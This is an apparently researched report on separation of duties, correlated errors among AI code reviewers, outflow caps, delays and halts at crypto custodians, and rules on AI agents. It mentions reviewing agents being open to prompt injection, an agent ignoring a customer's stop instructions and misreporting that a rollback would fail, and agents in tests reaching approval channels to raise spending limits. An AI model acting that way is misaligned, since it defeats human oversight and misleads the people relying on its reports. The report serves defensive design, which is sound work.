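Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no single party can complete it alone. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a version of this for computers, called separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one because different people, organizations or programs can hold the keys, so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. The paper's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command.

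David Clark and David Wilson brought the accountants' version of separation of duties into computer security in 1987, in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. In their example, a company buys goods in four steps: authorizing the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and authorizing the payment. An employee who can do all four can order from a company that doesn't exist and pay it. If a different person does each step, the books will match what happened unless some of them conspire. Clark and Wilson's most basic rule was that whoever creates or certifies a procedure for changing the data may not run it on live data. Under this rule, the author of an exchange's withdrawal software couldn't put it into operation.

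Separation of duties is often accompanied by least privilege, dual control and code review. Least privilege alone doesn't divide a task, because an account whose job is to both write and release wallet software needs permission to do both. Dual control concerns a single operation. The PCI Security Standards Council's *dual control* entry, written for firms that handle payment cards, calls for two or more separate entities, "usually persons", to act together. In its rules for encryption keys, the Missouri Office of Administration uses separation of duties to mean that more than one person handles an important activity, and dual control to mean that two people are present at the same time. Ordinary code review is mainly a way to find mistakes. It separates duties only if the author can neither merge the change without the reviewer nor alter it after approval.

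Separation of duties assumes that the parties will not fail together. This is reasonable to expect of people because they tend to make different mistakes, and because a dishonest employee who needs a colleague's help has to ask for it, which risks refusal and exposure. Clark and Wilson suggested making conspiracy even harder by choosing at random who performs a task. Choosing at random among copies of one model would achieve very little, since whatever misleads one copy will probably mislead the others.

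### One person behind several agents

If an engineer at a custodian has one agent raise a withdrawal limit, a second review the change and a third deploy it, all under the engineer's login, the repository records a single user. Saltzer and Schroeder used "principal" for the entity that receives permissions and treated it as the unit of accountability, so by their definition the three agents are one principal.

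Giving each agent its own account formally creates three principals, but the engineer can still instruct all of them, and so can anyone who takes over the engineer's laptop. LiteLLM's attacker needed two engineers' tokens to start and approve the October release. If a single engineer had directed agents in both roles, compromising that engineer's laptop might have been enough.

Small teams can't always give each role permanently to a different person. Nash and Poland, two British security consultants, described a dynamic form of the rule that businesses use for financial transactions, in which an employee may enter some payments and approve others, but never do both for the same payment. This can work for agents too, as long as the system compares the people behind the accounts. If it compares only account names, an engineer's second agent will pass as an independent reviewer.

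Suppose Alice's agent writes a change and Bob's agent approves it. This is safer than using one employee's agents for both roles, because an intruder would have to take over two people's access. But neither Alice nor Bob has read the change, and their agents' judgments may not be independent. If both agents use the same model, the second may well overlook a mistake that the first one made. They may also have read the same misleading bug report.

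### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose each of two reviewers misses a bad change with probability p. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability p². To allow for shared mistakes, let X be 1 when the first reviewer misses and 0 otherwise, and define Y the same way for the second. Each has variance p(1 − p). The correlation r between them is their covariance divided by that variance, so the covariance is r·p(1 − p), and

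P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

With p = 0.1, the results are:

| Correlation r | Both miss a bad change | Second reviewer misses what the first one missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

At r = 0.6, the firm pays for two reviews and reduces its misses by only about a third, from 10% to 6.4%.

Adding more reviewers may barely help. Suppose all the reviewers reach the same judgment on a share r of changes and judge the rest independently. Then the probability that n reviewers all miss a bad change is r·p + (1 − r)·pⁿ. This equals the formula above when there are two reviewers, and it stays above r·p, which is 6% here, no matter how many are added.

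Human reviewers' misses are also correlated. Some bad changes are harder to spot than others, so even two people who never speak to each other will tend to miss the same ones. If every reviewer catches the easiest 90% and misses the other 10%, the correlation r is 1 without any copying or collusion. A fair comparison is therefore between two agents and two real people, whose r is also above zero.

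Even a slight correlation between reviewers' misses matters when those misses are rare. If two reviewers each miss one bad change in a thousand, and their misses are independent, both will miss about one in a million. A correlation of 0.01 raises this to about 11 in a million. A custodian would need to run a very large number of test changes to detect the difference. Butler and Finelli argued similarly at NASA about separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, saying that experiments can't justify assuming the programs fail independently when failures must be extremely rare.

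The formula's largest omission is an adversary. Both p and r are averages over ordinary bad changes, but an attacker doesn't choose a change at random. If someone finds a kind of change that a model overlooks, every copy of the model is likely to overlook it. For that change, p is close to 1 whatever the average is, and a second copy adds little protection. A firm's employees have blind spots too, but an outsider can't study those employees at leisure the way they can study a commercial model.

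### Programs that fail together

The best-known test of the independence assumption concerned programs rather than reviewers. Some engineers had proposed having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions and taking the majority answer. This works well only if the versions fail on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) examined whether they do.

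Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared their answers with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures were independent, and eight failed together on two tests. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the early analysis found that these shared faults affected programs from both universities. For example, more than one student forgot the case in which the angle between three points is 180 degrees when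 checking whether they lie on a line.

Supporters of the method criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it. Their original conclusion applied only to one small problem, and they accepted that using several versions could still improve reliability, though perhaps by less than the theory predicts.

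In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million main tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. In 158 pairs of programs from different agent products, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

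Majority voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio only 419 times, so voting did remove rare mistakes made by a single program. But nearly a third of the trios still failed on some tests, and those failed about 416 times on average, almost as often as the worst trio. One would expect this pattern if two members shared a mistake and outvoted the third.

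### How often language models make the same mistakes

A reviewing agent could approve another agent's mistakes because it would have made them too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions with three wrong answers each, when two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. When the researchers used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

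The models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) agreed even more closely. Those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the models was right on each of 98.4% of the questions.

A firm that reviews code can let any single reviewer block a change. This catches more mistakes than a majority vote, which would overrule a reviewer who was alone in being right, but it also raises more false alarms. Knight and Leveson described a Swedish railway system that worked this way, turning the signals red when two programs disagreed.

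Failures in LLM-written code show similar correlations. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, most of them small or old, solve 224 programming problems. About 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain, and about 72% did so on extreme inputs. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and only 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Asking for unconventional solutions made hardly any difference. Telling a copy of the model that wrote the code to act as a skeptical security expert may therefore do little to make it an independent reviewer, although the study tested models as writers of code, not as reviewers.

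*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models on 568 questions. The typical range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If reviewers' misses had these correlations (r) and each reviewer missed 10% of bad changes (p = 0.1), two models would both miss 7.9% of bad changes, and two people would both miss 1.9% to 3.7%. But forecasting errors are a poor guide to misses in code review, partly because a surprising event makes most forecasters wrong in the same direction.

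In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. A fresh session of the same model found 56 of the errors, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. The two models missed the same 65 errors, whereas independent reviewers with the same success rates would both have missed about 54. This implies a correlation of about 0.31 between the models' misses. Together the two models found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%.

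Song's study is small, a program did the matching, and some records are hard to verify. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so part of the mixed pair's advantage may come from having a better reviewer rather than a different one.

These measures differ too much to give a single value of r for code review at a custodian, but they suggest that r is well above zero for different models and higher for copies of the same model. For copies, 0.6 is a plausible assumption, but nobody has measured r on code changes that could lose a custodian's coins.

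### The case for agent reviewers

An agent can read every change equally closely, however many there are, and it applies the same standards at any hour. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents are superseding human inspection.

Agents also find real defects when they review code. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write and review solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer could not run the code. When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts, the share of correct programs rose from 71.6% to 89.7%, using a total of about 44 cents and less than two minutes per problem. GPT-5.5's reviews of its own drafts raised the share to 84.5%, so review can be useful even when the same model wrote the code.

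A correlated agent may be a better second reviewer than an independent person who isn't paying attention. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, the miss rate was 11% for the classifier and 86% for people. If a second classifier had the same miss rate as the first, and the correlation r between their misses were 0.6, the pair would miss 7.1%. The first classifier paired with one of those people would miss 9.5%, even if the person's mistakes were independent. Reviewing code is a different task from approving commands, and a careful specialist would do much better than the people in that test. Still, a firm that replaces a useful agent with a hurried colleague may catch fewer ordinary mistakes.

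### The case against relying on them

Having a second agent review code can make the code worse. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts in the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, the share of correct programs fell from 91.4% to 82.8%. The reviewer repaired three programs and broke 13. It could change the programs because its task was to return a final version, not just to accept or reject the draft. A reviewer that rewrites a change becomes one of its authors, and nobody has reviewed the new version. A firm can avoid this by denying its reviewing agents permission to edit.

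Agents also object to correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate prompts, such as those that ask for an explanation of the decision, can increase this tendency. False objections waste time, and engineers who see many of them may start to ignore the valid ones.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models can't be relied on either to catch faults or to pass correct code unless they review it against a fixed standard of correctness. For a custodian, part of that standard could be a set of tests that people have approved and that the code author's agents can't change. For example, a test that checks whether the program refuses withdrawals over the limit would fail if someone removed the limit, whatever the author and reviewer believed about the change.

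*The End of Code Review* acknowledges that a model family may overlook the vulnerabilities it tends to write, and that reviewing agents are open to prompt injection. It recommends several reviewers, potentially using different models, and approval only if they all agree. This would help with shared mistakes but less with prompt injection, because every reviewer reads the same change and an attacker can try to write text that works on all of them.

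Much of the disagreement is about the purpose of the second duty. If it is to find mistakes, agents can do a large part of it and should be judged by their error rates. If it is to prevent one person or one intruder from completing the act alone, a high detection rate isn't enough, because the second party also has to be outside the first party's control. An employee who runs the reviewing agent can instruct it to approve a theft, without the risk of asking a colleague to do so.

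Saltzer and Schroeder allowed programs to hold one of the keys. An agent could in principle hold one if someone other than the author of a change configured the agent and ran it on a system the author couldn't reach. But it would still read whatever the author submitted, and persuasive text might win its approval. Such an agent is useful as an additional check that can block a change, but it is a weak safeguard if its approval is the only one required between one engineer and the signing service.

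### Which duties need a separate person

A firm can test its arrangement by naming one employee and asking whether that person, with every agent they can direct, could take a change from first draft to live operation. If the change could affect irreversible transfers, the answer should be no. The following division would achieve this:

| Duty | Can one employee's agents share it? | What has to be separate |
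|---|---|---|
| Drafting code, tests and documentation | Yes | Nothing beyond the usual limits on access |
| First review | Yes, preferably with a different model | The reviewing agent cannot edit the change |
| Tests that protect limits on transfers | They may propose them | Another person accepts the tests, and the author's agents cannot alter them |
| Final approval of a change that can reach the signing service | No | A person who did not assign the task, with their own login and device |
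| Deployment of that change | They may request it | The pipeline accepts only the exact version that the person approved |
| Deciding who holds each role | No | People outside the development team, using a system that development agents cannot reach |

The firm needs a separate person, identity and system for final approval. A second person can judge independently and refuse. A separate identity prevents the author's agents from approving under that person's name. A separate system keeps an intruder on the author's machine from reaching the approval. In *AI Agents Raised Crypto Spending Limits in Controlled Tests*, Jones (2026) reports that an approval step failed in tests at Cornell Tech and Yale if the agent could reach the approval channel.

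The approver can use an agent to examine the change, and should if it finds things that people miss. Ideally, this agent uses a different model from the author's, starts without the author's conversation and runs under the approver's control. The approver should read the parts of the change that affect money before seeing the agent's verdict, since someone who has already seen "no problems found" may look less closely.

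A custodian with a single engineer can't separate duties by adding agents. It needs another person, perhaps at an outside company, who understands the wallet software well enough to refuse a change and can do so without the engineer's permission.

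## Limits, delays and the ability to stop

A separate approver, a signer with its own rules and a narrow account for each agent make a false transfer less likely. They can still fail, so a custodian also has to decide how much it could lose when they do. That amount depends on how fast money can leave and how soon someone can stop it.

### What each control is for

An outflow cap limits how much value can leave in a given period. A time delay is a fixed wait between approving an action and executing it, during which someone can cancel it. An approved-destination list names the addresses that a wallet may pay. An emergency halt stops a system from carrying out new requests. Revocation cancels an existing permission, such as an access token or a standing authorization to move coins.

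| Control | Failure it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outflow cap | An intruder or a faulty program can get valid transfers signed | Losses up to the cap, repeated until someone notices |
| Time delay | Approvers made a mistake, or someone deceived them | Everything, if nobody looks during the wait |
| Approved-destination list | An intruder can choose where the money goes | Customer withdrawals, which may go to any address |
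| Emergency halt | False requests keep arriving and nobody yet knows why | Transfers that don't pass through the halted system |
| Revocation | An intruder or a malfunctioning agent still has a permission | Permissions missing from the firm's records |

A firm can combine limits and delays. For example, an exchange can accept any address a customer names but block large payments to a new address for the first day.

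### Stopping requests and canceling permissions

When Binance suspended withdrawals on October 29, 2026, the permissions that the thieves had already created kept working. According to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026), canceling them took so long because Binance's wallets divided signing among several machines. This made a key hard to steal, but it also meant that no single key could revoke the permissions at once in an emergency. Staff revoked the permission on one wallet at 00:10 UTC, four hours and five minutes after the first unauthorized transfer. A firm with such wallets can write its revocation procedure in advance and rehearse it with the people who would have to approve a revocation.

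Some permissions expire on their own, so nobody has to cancel them. A signed transaction on the Solana blockchain normally expires if the network doesn't record it within about 90 seconds. A feature called a durable nonce keeps the transaction valid until someone cancels it, which helps custodians whose offline signing takes longer. The thieves who robbed the trading service Drift in April 2026 relied on approvals that durable nonces kept valid.

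Solana developers propose to remove durable nonces, according to *Solana weighs durable nonce removal after Drift exploit* (Brooks, 2026), an AI-generated article reviewed by a human editor. The removal would happen no earlier than May 5, 2027, and only once a replacement exists. The candidate replacements would leave expiry and cancellation to programs on the blockchain, so a custodian would depend on whoever wrote those programs.

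### A bound on the loss

Let B be the balance that a compromised system can reach, C the cap per hour, and T the number of hours from the first false transfer until the last route is closed. The loss L is then at most

L ≤ min(B, C × T)

As an illustration, take the length of the Binance drain, 3 hours and 51 minutes, and assume a cap of $50 million an hour. The bound is 3.85 × $50 million, or about $193 million, which is 3% of the $6.34 billion that Binance lost. Other assumed caps give these bounds, in millions of dollars:

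| Cap per hour | Stopped after 15 minutes | After 1 hour | After 3 hours 51 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.5 | 50 | 193 |
| 200 | 50 | 200 | 770 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 1,000 | 3,850 |

The formula assumes that the allowance builds up evenly. If the software checks only that no more than $50 million leaves in any 60 minutes, a thief can take $50 million immediately and another $50 million after each hour, for $200 million in all. If the allowance resets on the hour, a thief who starts just before a reset could take $250 million. A daily cap of $1.2 billion allows the same average rate but lets a thief take the full amount in the first minute, so a cap over a short period protects the assets much better.

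The bound also fails if any route avoids the cap. According to Radar Digital, the thieves at Binance used their permissions to move assets outside the usual withdrawal system, so a cap in that system would not have counted those transfers. A cap at the signer would have to count each permission as a withdrawal of the whole balance it exposes. Otherwise it would count a transaction like Bybit's as zero, because that transaction moved no coins by itself.

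The compromised system must also be unable to raise the cap, for instance by using the token that deploys wallet software. A cap in dollars depends on a source of prices, so anyone who can make that source understate a coin's price can send more of the coin. Setting a separate cap for each major coin, in units of that coin, avoids this.

Reducing B helps even if nobody notices the theft. A firm can reduce it by keeping less in its hot wallets, but if a program refills them automatically from cold storage, B includes the refills.

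### Halts at BNB Chain and Lighter

On October 6, 2022, an attacker tricked a bridge on BNB Chain, a blockchain closely tied to Binance, into issuing new coins. Digital Money Box's *BNB Chain Halts Operations Following Massive Exploit* describes two transfers of a million BNB each. Haqshanas's *BNB Chain Back Online Following $568 Million Exploit* puts their combined value at about $590 million and reports that Binance's team asked the network's validators, the operators who record its transactions, to suspend the chain. BNB Chain estimated that the attacker had already moved between $100 million and $110 million to other blockchains, so the halt trapped roughly four-fifths of the coins.

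The halt worked because the attacker had not yet moved most of the coins and because a few dozen validators could agree quickly. An exchange that loses bitcoin has no comparable group to ask for a halt. The halt also stopped every other user's payments, and critics objected that a supposedly decentralized network could be switched off.

Lighter, a crypto trading service, used a narrower halt after a trader's access credential leaked. Its security council paused withdrawals, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great, and Lighter says this kept about $5 million from the attacker. The attacker still converted $10.4 million into ether.

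### Delays at Drift and Compound

Drift runs as a set of programs on Solana. Any two of the five members of its Security Council could change how those programs worked. The security company Range reports that on March 27, 2026, Drift moved these powers to a new wallet because a member was changing. The move also removed the delay on administrative actions, which Range says is typically 24 to 72 hours.

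Attackers had already obtained signatures from council members, probably by misleading them about what they were approving. The research firm Four Pillars says the attackers regained access to signers after the move. On April 1 they used approvals signed in advance to take over the council's powers. The security company BlockSec found that they then relaxed Drift's withdrawal protections and used a nearly worthless token at an inflated price to withdraw real assets. The theft took 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes, according to The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written article that credits the count to Elliptic.

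Estimates of the loss at Drift range from $280 million to $295 million. Drift suspended deposits and withdrawals (Garcia, 2026), but a halt had to come within minutes to save much of the money. At least 20 other services that had placed money with Drift lost a further $22 million or more, according to Nexus Mutual's *Drift Protocol*.

Drift blames the long-lived approvals and the compromise of several signers' approvals, as relayed by wublock in *Drift Loses $285 Million*. Nexus Mutual, which sells cover against such losses, argues that a delay of 24 to 48 hours would have changed the outcome. A delay would certainly have given Drift time, but someone would have had to notice the pending change, understand it and be able to cancel it without the deceived signers. QuillAudits, which sells security services, says that monitoring alerts could have flagged the removal of the delay on March 27,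 five days before the theft. It also suggests that an alert at the moment of the takeover might have allowed a response before the drain, but that is much less plausible because so little time was left.

A delay and an alarm would have worked well together at Drift, because the delay would have given people time to act on the alarm. The delay also has to apply to any loosening of the other limits. The attackers could relax Drift's withdrawal protections immediately, so they would probably have removed an outflow cap under the same administrative control too. Any change that removes the delay should also have to wait for that delay to pass.

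Brooks reports that Drift has since disabled long-lived approvals for its signers. Drift (2026) says that it plans a "security-first" relaunch and that Mandiant attributed the theft to a North Korean group.

Few published cases show a delay alone saving funds, partly because a failed theft leaves less to report. One case, at the lending service Compound, involved a disputed vote instead of a break-in. In July 2024 a group of large tokenholders narrowly won a vote to move about $24 million of the project's tokens into a vault the group had designed. The transfer was subject to a mandatory delay, during which the group agreed to cancel it in return for concessions.

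Compound's delay had also held up an urgent repair. In September 2021 a faulty upgrade began giving some users far too many tokens, with about $80 million at risk. Its founder, Robert Leshner, said that any repair had to go through a seven-day process, and more tokens became exposed before the repair took effect. If Compound had been able to pause payments without changing anything else, it could have kept its delay and limited the damage.

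### Whether detection could replace a cap

Many exchanges would prefer to let money move freely and react when something looks wrong. The Binance theft is a good test of this approach because the times of several events are public. FintecDaily's *币安63亿美元黑客攻击事件始末* (2026), which draws on New York Times reporting, says that unusual transfers began to alarm the company at around 4:20 p.m., apparently New York time. That is 20:20 UTC, 15 minutes after the first transfer.

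At almost the same moment, the thieves recorded their permissions on Ethereum. Three minutes and 24 seconds later, they emptied one wallet of 167,464 ether, 1.6 billion USDT and dozens of other tokens in a single transaction, according to 龙's *币安惊魂夜*. The security company Blockaid raised an alert in under two minutes, according to FintecDaily's *深度复盘币安 55 亿美元被盗案* (2026), and its automated analysis took 11 minutes to identify the method. Blockaid also concluded that a key had leaked, which conflicts with Binance's findings, but the dispute doesn't affect the timing.

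By the time of Blockaid's alert, that one transaction had taken about $2.5 billion, and more than $1 billion in bitcoin had left other wallets. An analyst cited by 龙 found that about $6.3 billion left in roughly 40 minutes. Stopping the theft after one hour instead of nearly four would therefore have saved very little. Fast detection is worth much more to a firm that has a cap. With a cap of $50 million an hour, stopping the theft that much sooner would have reduced the maximum loss from $193 million to $50 million.

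The response also took time to organize. About 100 people joined Binance's internal crisis group, according to FintecDaily. A group that large can help trace coins, but a firm needs to decide in advance which one or two members can order a halt.

A detector could stop even the first transfer if the signing service waited for its result before signing. It would then act as a limit with a flexible threshold, and might catch a suspicious payment well below any cap. But it would also miss some thefts and flag some legitimate payments. At an exchange with 100,000 withdrawals a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would hold up about 100 legitimate ones, and staff would be under pressure to make the detector more lenient. An intruder could also study normal withdrawals and imitate them to avoid detection, but a cap would still limit how much they could steal.

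A cap is also not enough without detection, because a theft at $50 million an hour could reach $1.2 billion if nobody noticed it for a day. An exchange needs the cap to limit losses from a fast theft and the detector to find a slow one.

### What limits and halts cost

After Binance restored withdrawals, customers took out a net $3.6 billion in cryptoassets, according to The Straits Times' *Binance details US$3.6 billion in net outflows after cyber theft* (2026). A cap of $50 million an hour would have spread those withdrawals over at least 72 hours. Customers who cannot withdraw for three days after a theft may well conclude that the exchange is insolvent, and more of them would then try to withdraw. A cap of $200 million an hour would have cut the wait to 18 hours, but the bound on the theft would have been $770 million. The largest exchanges probably need a cap closer to $200 million an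 hour, while a small custodian might never reach a cap of $50 million.

An organization can send requests that exceed a cap to people who check them through a separate system, instead of refusing them outright. A trading firm that sometimes needs $100 million within minutes can register its addresses beforehand and have a separate allowance for payments to them. An intruder who used that allowance could pay only the trading firm, unless they could also change the registered addresses.

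Someone could obstruct other customers by depositing and withdrawing repeatedly until the hourly cap is reached. Separate limits for each customer make this harder.

A halt is easier to misuse than a limit or a delay. An intruder could trigger one to extort the company or profit from the panic, and managers may use one to hide trouble. In June 2022 the crypto lender Celsius paused all withdrawals, citing "extreme market conditions", and it filed for bankruptcy a month later. A firm that lets a single employee stop signing could require a second person to confirm the halt within a few hours. If nobody did, payments could restart under a very low cap, which would limit losses if the halt was justified but nobody could be reached to confirm it.

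### When agents run the infrastructure

Faulty automation can cause large losses without any theft or AI. On August 1, 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital began using new software that a technician had failed to install on one of eight servers. The old code on that server sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market, and Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. US regulators found that Knight's systems had sent 97 emails mentioning an error before trading opened, but nobody had acted on them. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made the problem worse.

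Coding agents could make a change like Knight's across many systems in minutes and attempt repairs just as quickly. An organization can cap the changes themselves by limiting how many live systems an agent may alter in an hour. It can also run new wallet software for a day on a wallet with 1% of the funds before deploying it to the other wallets. If the software is faulty or malicious, B is then 1% of what it would have been, as long as the software cannot reach the other wallets.

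Agents also increase the number of permissions a firm may need to revoke. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 agent tasks a week and each creates three credentials. If the credentials last 90 days, nearly 39,000 are valid at any time. If they last an hour and the tasks run evenly around the clock, about 18 are valid. Nobody can check 39,000 credentials during a theft, and canceling them all at once could shut down services that customers need. An agent could help by keeping a current list of valid credentials and finding what further access each has been used to grant. If the agent can also revoke credentials, it has the power to halt operations and needs the same limits as an employee with that power.

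Any employee on duty should be able to halt the agents, through a system that the agents cannot alter. The halt has to cut off their credentials and network access, because an agent can ignore a message telling it to stop, as Replit's agent ignored a customer's instructions. It also has to stop any programs the agents have started, which may otherwise keep running. Agents can be allowed to trigger a halt, since they may notice a problem first, but only people should be able to lift it.

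Halting every agent may also disable the ones that watch for thefts or repair live systems. A halt partway through a task can leave wallet software half updated, with some machines following the old rules and others the new ones. Staff therefore need a way to restore the last complete version without an agent's help, and they need to practice it before an emergency.

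## What rules require, and who answers for an agent's act

Accountability for an act requires an identifiable party who authorized it, a record of the authorization, and someone who bears any loss. A coding agent owns nothing, so a person or a company always bears the loss from its acts. How the firm set up the agent and its records determines whether anyone can establish who authorized those acts.

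### Records of what an agent did

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to repair failing withdrawals, and the agent does so by raising a limit. The engineer authorized the repair but may never have thought about the limit. A firm can decide in advance that whoever assigns a task answers for what the agent does, and whoever granted the agent's access answers for the scope of that access. Otherwise, they can blame each other or the model.

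Logs can also identify the wrong person. The Binance attackers worked on one engineer's computer with a token from another engineer's computer, so a log of the deployment might record two people who had no part in it. Similarly, when an agent runs under a developer's login, the log can't show whether the developer typed a command, the agent chose it, or planted text led the agent to run it.

A better record would link the person who assigned the task, the agent's own login account, the model version, the permission the agent used and the exact change that somebody approved. The firm has to keep this record where neither the agent nor its user can edit it. An agent's own summary can't replace the record because it can be wrong. Replit's agent, for example, told its user that a rollback would not work, but the rollback worked.

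Rules differ on how long firms must keep logs. PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, requires a year. New York requires three years for security logs and five for records that can reconstruct financial transactions. Since 2022, CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team, has required 180 days. The Binance attackers used in October what they had learned in June, so 180 days would have left only a month or two to spare. Firms should also keep the agent's full transcripts, because the vendor may have retired the model before an investigation begins, and even the same model may act differently when rerun.

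### What the binding rules require

Five sets of rules cover much of the industry in Europe and the United States, plus most banks that send international payments. These are their main requirements as they stand in late 2026:

| Rules | Who must follow them | Access | Changes and separation of duties | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA (EU) | Banks, payment firms and licensed crypto firms | Least privilege; users identifiable at all times | Firms record, test and approve every change; approvers are independent of those who carry it out | The firm stays fully responsible; contracts for critical functions must allow audits |
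| MiCA (EU) | Crypto firms | Mostly left to DORA | Mostly left to DORA | The firm stays fully responsible |
| Part 500 (New York) | Banks, insurers and crypto firms with a state license | Least privilege, with a review at least once a year | Written procedures for secure development | Checks on suppliers and minimum security standards for them |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | Firms that handle card data | Least privilege for people and programs; shared accounts only as exceptions | Documented approval and testing; separate roles for test and live systems | Written agreements and a yearly check |
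| Swift's Customer Security Programme | Banks and others on Swift's network | Least privilege for operators | Separation of duties for operators | Equal protection for outsourced critical work |

DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has applied since January 2025 and is the most detailed of these on software. Its technical standards also require firms to test open-source code before putting it into live operation. Testing matters because the contract rules can't bind a volunteer package maintainer who has no contract with the firm.

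MiCA, the EU's law on crypto markets, adds little about engineering but a lot about who pays for losses. New York's custody guidance, updated in September 2025, has a similar emphasis. Under it, custodians should keep customers' coins separate from their own and not use them. This protects customers if the custodian goes bankrupt, but the guidance does not stop an agent from deploying a faulty withdrawal program.

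Under New York's cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, a firm's highest-ranking executive and its head of information security answer for its compliance. Each year, both must sign either a statement that the firm complied or one that identifies where it did not. The last of the regulation's 2023 amendments took effect in November 2025.

Card networks enforce PCI DSS through contracts. Swift, which started its security program after the Bangladesh Bank theft, requires each user to have an independent assessment and report the results every year. Users must report on the 2026 version of the controls by December 31. One mandatory control requires users to keep transactions within the bounds of normal business, which is the closest any of these five rules comes to a limit on outflows.

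Some jurisdictions limit how much an exchange can lose at once. Since 2020, Japan has required exchanges to keep at least 95% of customers' crypto in cold wallets and to hold an equal amount of their own coins against the rest. Hong Kong's licensing rules require 98% in cold storage. These rules limit losses from any cause, unless a program can refill the hot wallets from cold storage on its own.

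### What authorities have said about AI agents

On October 7, 2026, Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. They cover generative AI and AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. Boards and senior managers must oversee the risks, with clear accountability. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that firms also answer for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide. A custodian in Singapore therefore couldn't excuse a loss by blaming the model's vendor.

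The guidelines' expectations on oversight do not start until October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle do not start until October 2028. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS will ask firms in 2027 what further guidance they need on agents. Singapore's banks already have more practical guidance in a handbook on generative AI safeguards, which their association published in March 2026. One of the handbook's two case studies is about generating code, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia.

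In November the head of MAS, Chia Der Jiun, warned consumers not to give AI agents the login details of their financial accounts. *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief* (Goh, 2026) reports that MAS will develop a "know your agent" protocol that banks could use to check an agent's identity and authority. *MAS warns against giving AI agents login details of financial accounts* (CNA, 2026) adds that the protocol would show the limits of the agent's access. MAS was talking about customers' agents, but an agent using a developer's login inside a custodian raises the same problem, and the custodian is in a much better position to fix it.

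The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators but can't bind them, wants tighter controls on agents in finance. It warned in June that the risks can "materialise at great speed", according to The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

In Japan, Deloitte Tohmatsu's research paper for the financial regulator focuses on outsourcing. It is not the regulator's official view, but it was meant partly to inform a revision of the supervisory guidelines. The paper counts only 17 breaches through third parties since 2023, but these rank high by amount lost. It says exchanges should examine how a supplier manages access, program changes and its own subcontractors. An exchange that relies on an outside audit of the supplier should check what the audit left out, when it took place, and whether the supplier fixed the faults it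 found. The paper also recommends that exchanges add their own approvals, usage limits and automatic suspension, because a supplier may still fail. These measures would also suit a firm buying a coding agent.

### Supervisors after the Binance theft

The Financial Services Regulatory Authority (FSRA) in Abu Dhabi's financial center licenses Binance's main platform. In its first statement, on October 30, the regulator said its priorities were client protection and orderly markets, according to *FSRA confirms close engagement with Binance following security breach* (Ata, 2026).

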